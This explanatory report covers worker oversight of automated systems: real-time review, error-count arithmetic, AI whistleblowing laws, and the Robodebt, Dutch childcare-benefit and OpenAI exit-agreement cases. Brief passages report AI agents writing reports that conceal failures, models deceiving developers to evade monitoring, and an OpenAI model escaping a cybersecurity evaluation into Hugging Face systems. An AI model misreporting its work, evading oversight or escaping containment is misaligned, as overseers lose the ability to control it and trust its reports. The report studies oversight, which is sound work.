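# Worker oversight of automated systems through whistleblowing, unions and human review

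## Workers who oversee automated systems, and what a real-time check requires

In worker oversight of automated systems, people watch, check and correct the software they work with. An automated system is software, with or without AI, that makes or recommends decisions or carries out actions in a work process. An overseer is a worker whose job includes checking such a system. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), overseers are usually domain experts, who know the work well enough to judge an output, or people specially trained to spot AI failures.

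An overseer who finds a fault has four channels. The first is whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger at work to someone inside the organisation, to an authority or to the public. The second is advice from a lawyer, a technical specialist or a professional body on what the fault is and what the worker may do about it. The third is a union or a works council (a body that a firm's employees elect, with legal rights to information and consultation), through which workers can raise the fault with the employer together. The fourth is human review, in which a person with the power to change an output examines it and, if necessary, overrides it by replacing or disregarding it. Whether any of these stops an error while the system is still running depends on what the worker can see and do, and on how long each step takes.

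### Four overseers

A claims examiner works at an insurer or benefit agency where software recommends paying or refusing a claim, or refuses it outright. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes similar real cases, in which welfare agencies use algorithms to determine eligibility and child services workers use predictive models to decide which families to investigate. Staff in these offices have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual cases, and these duties conflict. Software helps apply the rules consistently, and the examiner is there largely to respond to the details of each case. A wrong refusal can look the same as a right one until somebody reads the medical letter in the file.

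A nurse on a ward with an early-warning system receives alerts when a patient's readings look dangerous. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe an intensive care clinician who can override the system's priorities, adjust the alarm thresholds, or call senior staff when the system misses a pattern. The alerts go out whether or not the clinician does anything. The nurse can see a false alarm, but a missed deterioration produces no alert, so the nurse has to notice it by observing the patient. Baum and Laux add that after long use, clinicians come to perceive risk through the system's model, which weakens the independent judgement they need to correct it.

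The third overseer is a software engineer who approves the changes of an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human input between them. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users approved 97% of these requests, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports. This figure alone means little, since most commands are harmless. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, however, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic published the result in support of a product change. Since that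 change took effect in August 2026, an automated check has reviewed each action by default on several subscription plans, and the engineer steps in mainly when the check blocks an action and the agent finds no safer alternative.

Last, a safety researcher at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, studies how a model behaves in tests and in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed but that it observed during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and gave users more control, then restored limited access. The researcher may therefore have to recognise a kind of error that nobody has yet listed.

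These jobs differ in how closely they deal with individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people halt or override individual outputs. In the systemic layer, developers monitor the system's overall behaviour and retrain or redesign it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a clinical safety officer looks for trends across many. The examiner, the nurse and the engineer work mostly in the real-time layer, and the researcher works mostly in the systemic layer. One person can hold several roles, and the engineer nearly always does because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out, the user of an agent is both trying to get a task done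 and responsible for supervising the agent.

### Before, during and after the action

A person can approve an action before it happens, supervise while it happens, or review it afterwards. Baum and Laux compare approval to a gate, because the process yields no decision without the person's contribution. They compare supervision to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. A widely used scale of automation levels puts approval and supervision next to each other, as if they differed by one step. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto.

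When the overseer is busy or absent, claims pile up at a gate and somebody complains about the backlog. With a veto window, the refusals still go out, including the wrong ones, and the office appears to be running well.

Review afterwards includes the daily log, the weekly audit and the sample of closed files. It can improve how the system treats the next case, but it comes too late for the decision under review. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however quickly or slowly the process runs. An examiner who reads a week's refusals before the office posts the letters is still checking before the fact. An engineer who hears of a deleted database ten seconds after the deletion is too late to intervene. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent's asking only after an irreversible action as "notification rather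 than control".

A real-time check is one that can prevent or stop an error before its effects spread or become hard to reverse. This definition is slightly wider than Baum and Laux's test because it includes an examiner who reverses a refusal the same afternoon, before the claimant has missed a rent payment.

Operators of AI agents often combine the positions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents built on large language models, describes approval before each consequential action, review of results before the agent continues, and escalation triggers. Triggers let the agent run until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. They spare the overseer many routine questions. But they depend on someone having foreseen the signal, and the failures OpenAI found in internal use were ones its tests had missed.

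Each position also gives a different view of the work. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its single requests, which suggests that people engage more with a plan. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. If the engineer reviews the plan instead of the commands, the commands therefore need some other check.

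Some automated processes are too fast for a person to check in real time. Baum and Laux note that nobody can supervise a car's emergency braking as it happens, though a person can set the trigger distance in advance and revise it later.

### Conditions for a real-time check

A real-time check works only if the worker sees the error, understands it, has time to deal with it, has the power to act, and does not suffer for acting.

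Workers need some cue to notice an error, and Gaube and colleagues describe how systems hide cues, delay them or scatter them across several screens. AI agents can also produce reports that conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so the record itself may be misleading. Even when a cue is in plain view, workers may miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or overlook problems the machine doesn't flag.

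Workers also have to understand what they notice. A nurse who sees an odd reading has to know whether a loose sensor or a failing heart caused it, and what to do in either case. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers take shortcuts at this step, such as treating code as correct because it passes its tests.

The time needed to check an automated system's output is easy to underestimate. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and intended to help design better interfaces, so they provide no detection rate, but workers with a queue of outputs to review can face similar time pressure.

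Power to act means having a working control and permission to use it. Its strongest form is stop authority, the recognised power to halt a process immediately without prior approval. The last condition, freedom from punishment, covers both dismissal and slower penalties, such as missed targets, awkward meetings and a reputation for holding things up.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a different list. In their account an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

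- causal power: the person can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk and how to avert it;
- self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

Epistemic access consists of seeing and understanding, and causal power is the power to act. Sterz and colleagues rule out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an override that the organisation ignores by default. They treat time pressure as something that undermines the conditions on their list, rather than listing time separately. A few seconds may be too short to grasp a warning, and if the override is available only for a split second, the overseer loses causal power too.

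The main difference between the two lists is punishment. Sterz and colleagues come closest to covering it when they discuss accountability and note that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it. They class this as a problem of intentions, which seems to put the fault in the wrong place, because the employer wrote the reporting rule. Their causal power condition doesn't cover punishment either, since they count an unattractive option as a real one. An examiner who loses a bonus for every override would still have causal power, but might never use it. Gaube and colleagues, who build on the four conditions, get closer by including the overseer's willingness and the economic and reputational damage from intervening among the factors that decide whether an intervention happens. For workers, it makes sense to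 keep freedom from punishment as a separate condition, since the employer can meet or break it.

The five conditions are necessary for a real-time check but do not guarantee one, because they do not cover the overseer's state or motives. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They also imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides good scores for applicants of colour. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have the alert on the screen, the training, a free minute, the authority and a supportive manager, and still miss the alert.

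### How many errors get through

The cost of a slow check is a matter of multiplication:

errors before correction = decisions per hour × error rate × response time

Response time runs from the first error to the moment when somebody corrects or stops the system. It is the sum of four delays:

response time = noticing + reporting + deciding + acting

These roughly follow the oversight loop that Gaube and colleagues describe: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. Reporting is an added step when the person who notices the error is not the person who may act on it. A nurse who can silence a false alarm has no reporting delay, but reporting may account for most of the total delay when an examiner has to write to a manager, who then writes to the software supplier.

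Suppose a system decides 600 claims an hour and wrongly refuses 2% of them, which makes 12 wrong refusals an hour.

| Response time | In working hours | Wrong refusals before correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1/120 | about 0.1 |
| One eight-hour day | 8 | 96 |
| Three months (13 weeks of 40 hours) | 520 | 6,240 |

The first wrong refusal, which starts the clock, comes on top unless the check catches it before it takes effect.

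At 600 claims an hour, one arrives every six seconds. If a proper reading takes five minutes, the office would need 50 examiners reading without a break to approve every claim, and the software would save rather little. Most offices would therefore have people read a sample, and most of the delay would then come from noticing an error. One examiner who reads decisions at random, five minutes each, will on average reach the first wrong refusal at the fiftieth file, after a little over four hours, by which time the system has made about 50 wrong refusals.

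Preselecting outputs for review, which Sterz and colleagues mention as one aid to oversight, helps a great deal. In the example, if the system refuses a fifth of all claims, one refusal in ten is wrong. An examiner who reads only refusals then finds the first wrong one after ten files on average. That takes 50 minutes, during which the system makes about ten wrong refusals. Both figures optimistically assume that the examiner recognises the error on reading it and that one wrong refusal is enough to raise the alarm.

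Overseers can sometimes influence the other terms of the formula too. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting them slow the system's output. Halving the pace to 300 claims an hour halves the number of errors for any given response time. The error rate depends mostly on whoever builds and maintains the software, and it may not stay at 2%. If an update raises it to 10%, a day's delay results in 480 wrong refusals.

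The formula counts errors but not how serious each one is. An agency can reverse a wrong refusal and pay the arrears, although the claimant may have borrowed or gone without in the meantime. The nurse's ward involves far fewer decisions, but even the first missed deterioration in a patient may cause harm that cannot be undone.

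## Whistleblowing law: who is protected, for reporting what, and how long it takes

A worker who cannot change an automated system's output can still report a problem to somebody who can. Whistleblowing law mostly governs how that worker is treated afterwards. It sets the conditions a report must meet to be a protected disclosure, for which the employer may not punish the person who made it. It also forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm because of a report or objection. Some of these laws set a deadline for the recipient to reply. The system normally keeps running while the worker waits, so this time counts towards response time.

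Since 2025, several governments have passed or proposed whistleblowing rules for people who work on AI. Most of these rules suit a safety researcher at a frontier developer much better than a claims examiner, who usually has to rely on older, more general laws.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The European Parliament's *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law* describes the directive's rules as common minimum standards, so a country may protect more people or cover more subjects.

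The Directive already protects a wide range of people, including employees, civil servants, self-employed contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and suppliers' staff, provided they learned of the breach through work. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe at the time that the information was true and concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. Their motive for reporting does not affect their protection.

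The range of subjects is narrower, because the Directive covers only listed areas of EU law. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* gives public procurement, financial services, product safety and transport safety as examples. Consumer protection, public health and personal data are also listed. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has extended the Directive to breaches of that Act. An engineer who reports that a developer skipped a risk assessment required by the AI Act now has the same protection as one who reports a breach of product safety rules.

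A worker can report internally or go straight to a public authority. Private employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel. The employer must acknowledge the report within seven days and then has up to three months to tell the worker what it has done or plans to do, and why. A national authority has the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give this feedback in justified cases.

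Both must also follow up diligently. Under the European Union directive, follow-up means checking whether the report is accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. It can also include closing the procedure. An employer that investigates, finds no breach and explains this to the worker after three months has complied with the directive, even if that finding is wrong.

Going public is riskier for the worker. The Directive protects a public disclosure only in these situations:

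- the worker has reported to an authority, directly or after trying the employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible;
- the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

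Only the Directive's exception for imminent danger comes close to the speed of a real-time check, because the worker does not have to wait for any deadline to pass. However, a court may decide much later whether the worker's grounds were reasonable, and the worker has no protection if they were not.

A worker who claims retaliation has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the report caused the harm unless the employer proves that it had another, justified reason.

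The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the authority for general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 the Commission opened an online tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and receive updates and answer questions through an encrypted inbox. The Directive also protects people who report to EU bodies, but it sets deadlines for member states' own authorities, so the three-month deadline may not apply to reports made to the AI Office.

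### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of the law is about transparency. Developers must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law's separate whistleblower provisions protect far fewer people than the EU's rules do.

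A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A safety researcher is clearly covered. A salesperson who reads an alarming message in a shared channel is not, and an engineer who maintains the data centre probably isn't either. The definition also excludes contractors.

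Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

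The employee may take the report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and the general public are not on this list. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, and the developer may not use a contract to prevent the report.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. The company must update the whistleblower every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. The law requires more frequent updates than the EU directive does, but it sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

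#### Is SB 53 too narrow?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object to the catastrophic threshold and prefer a test of "substantial and specific" danger, which US federal law has used for decades to protect government employees. They note that courts have not read this test as requiring a catastrophe. Their article is advocacy, and Koch founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, but the tests do differ. Sayidali and colleagues mention the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw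 that break-in could have called it a substantial and specific danger, but would have found it much harder to call it a likely cause of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. Staff at these companies handle trade secrets, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and unfixed security flaws. Giving every employee the right to disclose them widely could itself cause harm. People outside the safety team may also see only part of the evidence, and unfounded reports take up time that investigators may need for serious ones.

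The argument about trade secrets supports limiting who may receive a report, which SB 53 already does. A data-centre engineer who writes to the Attorney General in confidence reveals nothing to a competitor. It is hard to see why the law should protect a researcher who sends such a letter but not an engineer. The worry about unfounded reports is more serious, but requiring reasonable cause should exclude many of them. Nobody has shown how many extra reports a wider law would produce, or how many of them would be useful.

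The gap is also somewhat smaller than the definition of a covered employee suggests. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a much older provision, protects employees of any company who tell a government agency, or someone at work with authority over the matter, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Because SB 53's transparency rules are state law, the older provision should protect the engineer who reports that a developer is ignoring its own published safety framework. But the engineer has no clear protection in California for reporting a danger that breaks no law, whereas the safety researcher is protected if that danger is catastrophic.

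### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee. It had not become law by November 2026.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would protect workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. A vulnerability could be a lapse that might let a foreign entity steal the technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the vulnerability or violation exists. The bill offers no financial reward,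 whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud.

Accounts differ on whether the bill protects contractors, which matters to anyone who works for a developer through an agency. Legal 500 lists independent contractors among the people the bill protects, but Sayidali and colleagues describe covering contractors as an improvement in a later version. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

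The bill also deals with contracts. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office cites allegations that AI companies use restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which discourage current and former staff from speaking to the government. Sayidali and colleagues write that the federal proposals would also bar employers from using arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep retaliation cases out of court. They still see gaps in the proposals and want Congress to close them with tools from other federal whistleblower laws.

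In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips most of the usual steps but fails if one senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how senators from both parties blocked a series of bills by objecting during their last week before the election campaign. Grassley's bill did not pass either, and Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November.

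The defence bill remained the likelier route, but it was also unsettled in mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine predicted then that Congress would resolve it at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill.

Congress could also change the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would require developers of the largest models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The office of one of the lawmakers behind the wider package says the Act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. If a federal safety law replaced SB 53's transparency rules but left its whistleblower provisions in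 place, it would still change what California workers can report, because breaches of those rules are one of the two things SB 53 protects workers for reporting.

### New York's portal

New York has instead asked for reports directly. Attorney General Letitia James issued an industry-wide alert encouraging people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to submit confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the laws she could use to follow up on complaints include the state's SHIELD Act, which covers data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. From 1 January 2027 she will also be able to sue large developers that break the RAISE Act, New York's own frontier safety law, which will require them to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly.

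Workers can send reports through the portal, but their protection from retaliation comes mainly from section 740 of New York's Labor Law. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of legal violations. Under section 740, an employee or contractor can also report a practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. The section covers every industry, so it applies to claims offices as well as AI laboratories.

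The Mondaq briefing advises AI companies to expect more complaints, preserve documents, and check that employees have meaningful ways to raise concerns internally. It mentions no deadline for the Attorney General to reply to a complaint.

### Companies' own channels

Most reports start inside the company. An internal report can be the fastest, because the recipient may be able to fix the fault the same day. How well this works depends on the company's policy: who may use the channel, who reads the report, whether that person can act, and what happens if the report accuses a senior manager.

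The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, graded seven AI companies in July 2025. Its *AI Safety Index* found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which includes an anonymous hotline. OpenAI published the policy after an outcry in 2024 over exit agreements that could cost departing staff their equity if they criticised the company. The other six companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Anthropic had published one relevant commitment, an anonymous process for reporting breaches of its safety framework, but this covers much less than a full policy would. The index predates SB 53, so its findings on who has published a policy may be out of date.

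The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, campaigns for all frontier developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. A company risks little by publishing, since a policy should contain no trade secrets. Job applicants can then compare employers, and contractors can find out whether the reporting channel is open to them before they have anything to report. Outsiders can also check the policy against SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous process and to tell covered employees about their rights, but does not require them to publish the policy.

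A good policy can still fail in practice. To judge whether a policy works, outsiders would need to know how many reports the company received, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change.

### Two reports

Suppose the safety researcher finds that a model the company plans to release on Friday can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Suppose also that the claims examiner finds that the software wrongly refuses 2% of claims.

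| Law | Model that could cause mass casualties | Claims system that wrongly refuses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Covered if the developer is breaching the AI Act | Covered only if the refusals involve a breach in a listed area, such as data protection |
| SB 53 | Covered for staff responsible for such risks | Not covered |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Covered if the danger involves a violation of law | Covered if the refusals violate a law |
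| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Would be covered | Possibly covered, if the refusals break a federal law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Covered | Covered if the refusals violate a law or endanger public health |

The researcher's position is fairly strong. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks of this kind, so releasing the model without doing so would be a breach, though the danger itself is not. Since the damage could be irreversible, the researcher could probably go public before Friday. In California, SB 53 protects a report to the Attorney General but not to a newspaper.

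A worker who reports to either place is not guaranteed an answer by Friday. The first monthly update required by SB 53 could arrive weeks after the release, and the law sets no deadline for the Attorney General. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone or deceived its developer will usually not count as an incident.

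The examiner first has to answer a harder question, whether a 2% error rate is illegal. Human examiners also make mistakes, and few laws set a maximum error rate. In the EU, social security is not one of the Directive's listed areas, so an examiner at a benefit agency needs another legal basis for protection. Data protection law is the most promising if the software makes decisions alone without the safeguards EU law requires, or uses inaccurate personal data. The AI Act classifies software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but the duties for such systems did not yet apply in November 2026, so there was no breach of them to report.

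An American examiner's protection depends on the employer and the state. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants and, according to Legal 500, protects those who expose illegality, waste or corruption, so it may protect an examiner at a federal benefit agency. An examiner at a private insurer in California would have to identify a law that the refusals violate, such as a rule on the fair handling of claims. In New York, an examiner at a health insurer could argue instead that refusing necessary treatment endangers public health. The pending federal bill might also help, because Grassley's office describes it as covering people who deploy AI as well as those who develop it. But it would not help if the claims software contained no AI.

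Suppose the examiner works in the EU and the report qualifies. The insurer acknowledges it after seven days and gives feedback three months later. By then 14 weeks have passed and, at 12 wrong refusals an hour for 40 hours a week, the system has made 6,720 wrong refusals. If the insurer changes nothing, the examiner can go to an authority, which may take another seven days to acknowledge the report and, in a justified case, six months to give feedback. Those 27 weeks bring the total to 19,680 wrong refusals. Going straight to the authority would have saved the first 14 weeks. All of these periods are within the legal limits, and they end with a reply, which may not lead to a correction.

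These are deadlines. Data on how long cases actually take is hard to find, so the typical duration is unknown. Under the European Union directive, member states' annual statistics are meant to cover the number of reports, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, and any financial damage, but not how long cases took. California's Attorney General must publish a first annual summary of reports from covered employees in 2027.

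A protected report also does not require anyone to switch the system off, because protection from retaliation governs only how the employer treats the worker. The power to stop a system comes from other laws, and authorities can choose whether to use it. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a data protection authority can ban an insurer from processing data in a certain way. Both will usually want evidence first, which takes time to gather. In California, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53's transparency rules, but the law creates no procedure for halting a model.

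Under both the EU whistleblowing directive and California's SB 53, a worker who suffers retaliation can ask a court for interim relief, such as a temporary return to the job, before the case is decided. Neither law lets the worker ask for a similar order to pause the system they reported.

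## What happened when workers reported faults and dangers

Legal deadlines for answering a worker's report are months long. In two public scandals with unusually full records, in Australia and the Netherlands, staff gave clear written warnings, but the authorities took years to change course. Some responses came faster at the frontier developers, but the facts there are harder to establish because much of the evidence comes from anonymous staff or people in dispute with their employer.

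Well-known cases like these are a selected sample, because no public inquiry follows when an examiner reports a faulty rule and a manager quickly fixes it, or when a worker notices a fault and keeps quiet. The cases help explain how reports fail, but nobody can work out from them how often reports fail.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded money back from welfare recipients who, by its calculations, had earned more than they declared. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019, first as a manual programme and later online. It mainly relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual pay from tax records evenly over the year, although entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

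Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaged over the year, that income is $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 from each fortnightly claim. Recipients then had to prove that the debt was wrong, and The Canberra Times reports that this often meant enormous efforts to collect evidence.

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland for the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink. She saw files containing evidence that people owed nothing. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore this evidence, and that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", as quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In February 2017 she emailed the head of the department,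 Kathryn Campbell. According to The Northern Daily Leader, Taylor wrote that Centrelink was in effect stealing from its customers and that Campbell had been misled about the robodebt scheme.

Other people gave warnings too. While the scheme was still a proposal, an official drafted an email that said current policy and legislation did not support it, but the final wording was milder. The tax office wrote to the department in December 2016 about the use of its data. After the public inquiry, the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU) said the scheme had continued despite serious and sustained warnings from experts, including frontline staff.

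The department carried on with the scheme. A Royal Commission found that Campbell was not interested in hearing about problems from anyone, and that she had known the original proposal was misleading and said nothing. In 2018 the department's secretary raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief counsel, but the scheme continued for at least most of a year afterwards. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later examined this episode among others.

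The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that the scheme stopped only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, and puts the end in 2020. Noticing and reporting the problem took months, but deciding what to do about it took years. Even using the earlier date of November 2019, the correction came 33 months after Taylor's email to Campbell and more than three and a half years after her first warning. Over four-fifths of the scheme's life came after that first warning.

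By the time the scheme ended, the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). That averages more than 7,000 people for each month the scheme ran. A class action ended in 2020 with a $1.8 billion settlement that covered refunds and compensation.

Taylor retired in July 2017, while the scheme was still running, and gave evidence to the Royal Commission in December 2022. Campbell was later found to have breached public service rules 12 times, and The New Daily (2024) lists an inadequate response to whistleblower complaints among the breaches.

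The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Under two of these, the agency would consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and managers would review and answer staff feedback. Another would pause debt recovery in most circumstances while somebody reviews or disputes the debt. This would have helped many of the people in Taylor's files. But none of the recommendations would give a compliance officer the power to refuse to raise a debt that the evidence contradicts.

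### The Palmen memo

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly withdrew childcare benefit from parents it suspected of fraud. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the authority's benefits department, examined an early group of cases called CAF-11 and warned about the conduct of officials. Her warning did not concern a software fault, but it met the same obstacles as a report about an automated system would in a large agency.

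Palmen set out her findings in a memo dated 13 March 2017, days after the country's highest administrative court ruled against the tax authority. According to NL Times' *Finance Ministry had "signal" that critical memo in allowance scandal was made*, she wrote that the authority had unlawfully cancelled the allowance of some 300 parents and should compensate them. She also asked how parents' objections could have gone untouched for two years, according to a letter from the tax authority itself (Belastingdienst, 2020).

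Some members of the department's management team discussed the memo with Palmen or with each other in 2017. They did not follow the advice to compensate the parents, according to the record of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. In July 2019 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws filed a freedom-of-information request for memos on such cases sent to the state secretary, the minister's deputy. The accounting firm PwC, which later reconstructed the memo's history for the government, found that the authority's reply left out Palmen's memo. The omission could have an innocent explanation, since her memo had gone to managers rather than the state secretary. But the authority did not give the memo to the parliamentary inquiry into the affair either.

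The ministry has confirmed receiving a "signal" that somebody may have made the memo disappear on purpose, NL Times reports. RTL and the newspaper Trouw have also reported that two top officials lied under oath about knowing of the memo. A tip-off to the ministry does not prove these allegations.

Parliament obtained the memo because one of its members, Pieter Omtzigt, asked for it by name. The government released part of it on 20 October 2020 and the whole text on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a government letter to parliament. The first disclosure therefore came three years and seven months after the warning, and full disclosure almost three years and nine months after it.

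The delay before correction is harder to state as one number. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020) shows that Omtzigt made his request in a meeting on the progress of a recovery operation for parents, so some correction had begun before the memo came out. Correction was still incomplete in September 2025, eight and a half years after the memo, when, according to an internal document, parents were not receiving all the relevant papers from their files.

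Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation. De Kruif reports in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* that her ministry said the 2025 warning never reached her.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

Several safety staff left OpenAI in the first half of 2024, some because of what they had seen there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control such systems, complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power OpenAI had promised. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety.

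Departing employees also faced exit agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Those who broke the agreement could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth far more than their salaries. Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so he could speak freely.

The terms became public in May 2024. On 18 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was embarrassed by them and would change the agreement, according to TechRepublic. How much he had known is disputed. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes an affidavit in which Todor Markov, a former researcher, stated that Altman first denied knowing of the agreements and that documents bearing his signature then surfaced. Markov's statement supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is one side's evidence, though whether Altman signed can be checked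 against the documents.

On 4 June, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter on the "Right to Warn". They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and to end retaliation. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations, and a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously. Altman's promise two weeks earlier had evidently not persuaded them that it was safe to use their names.

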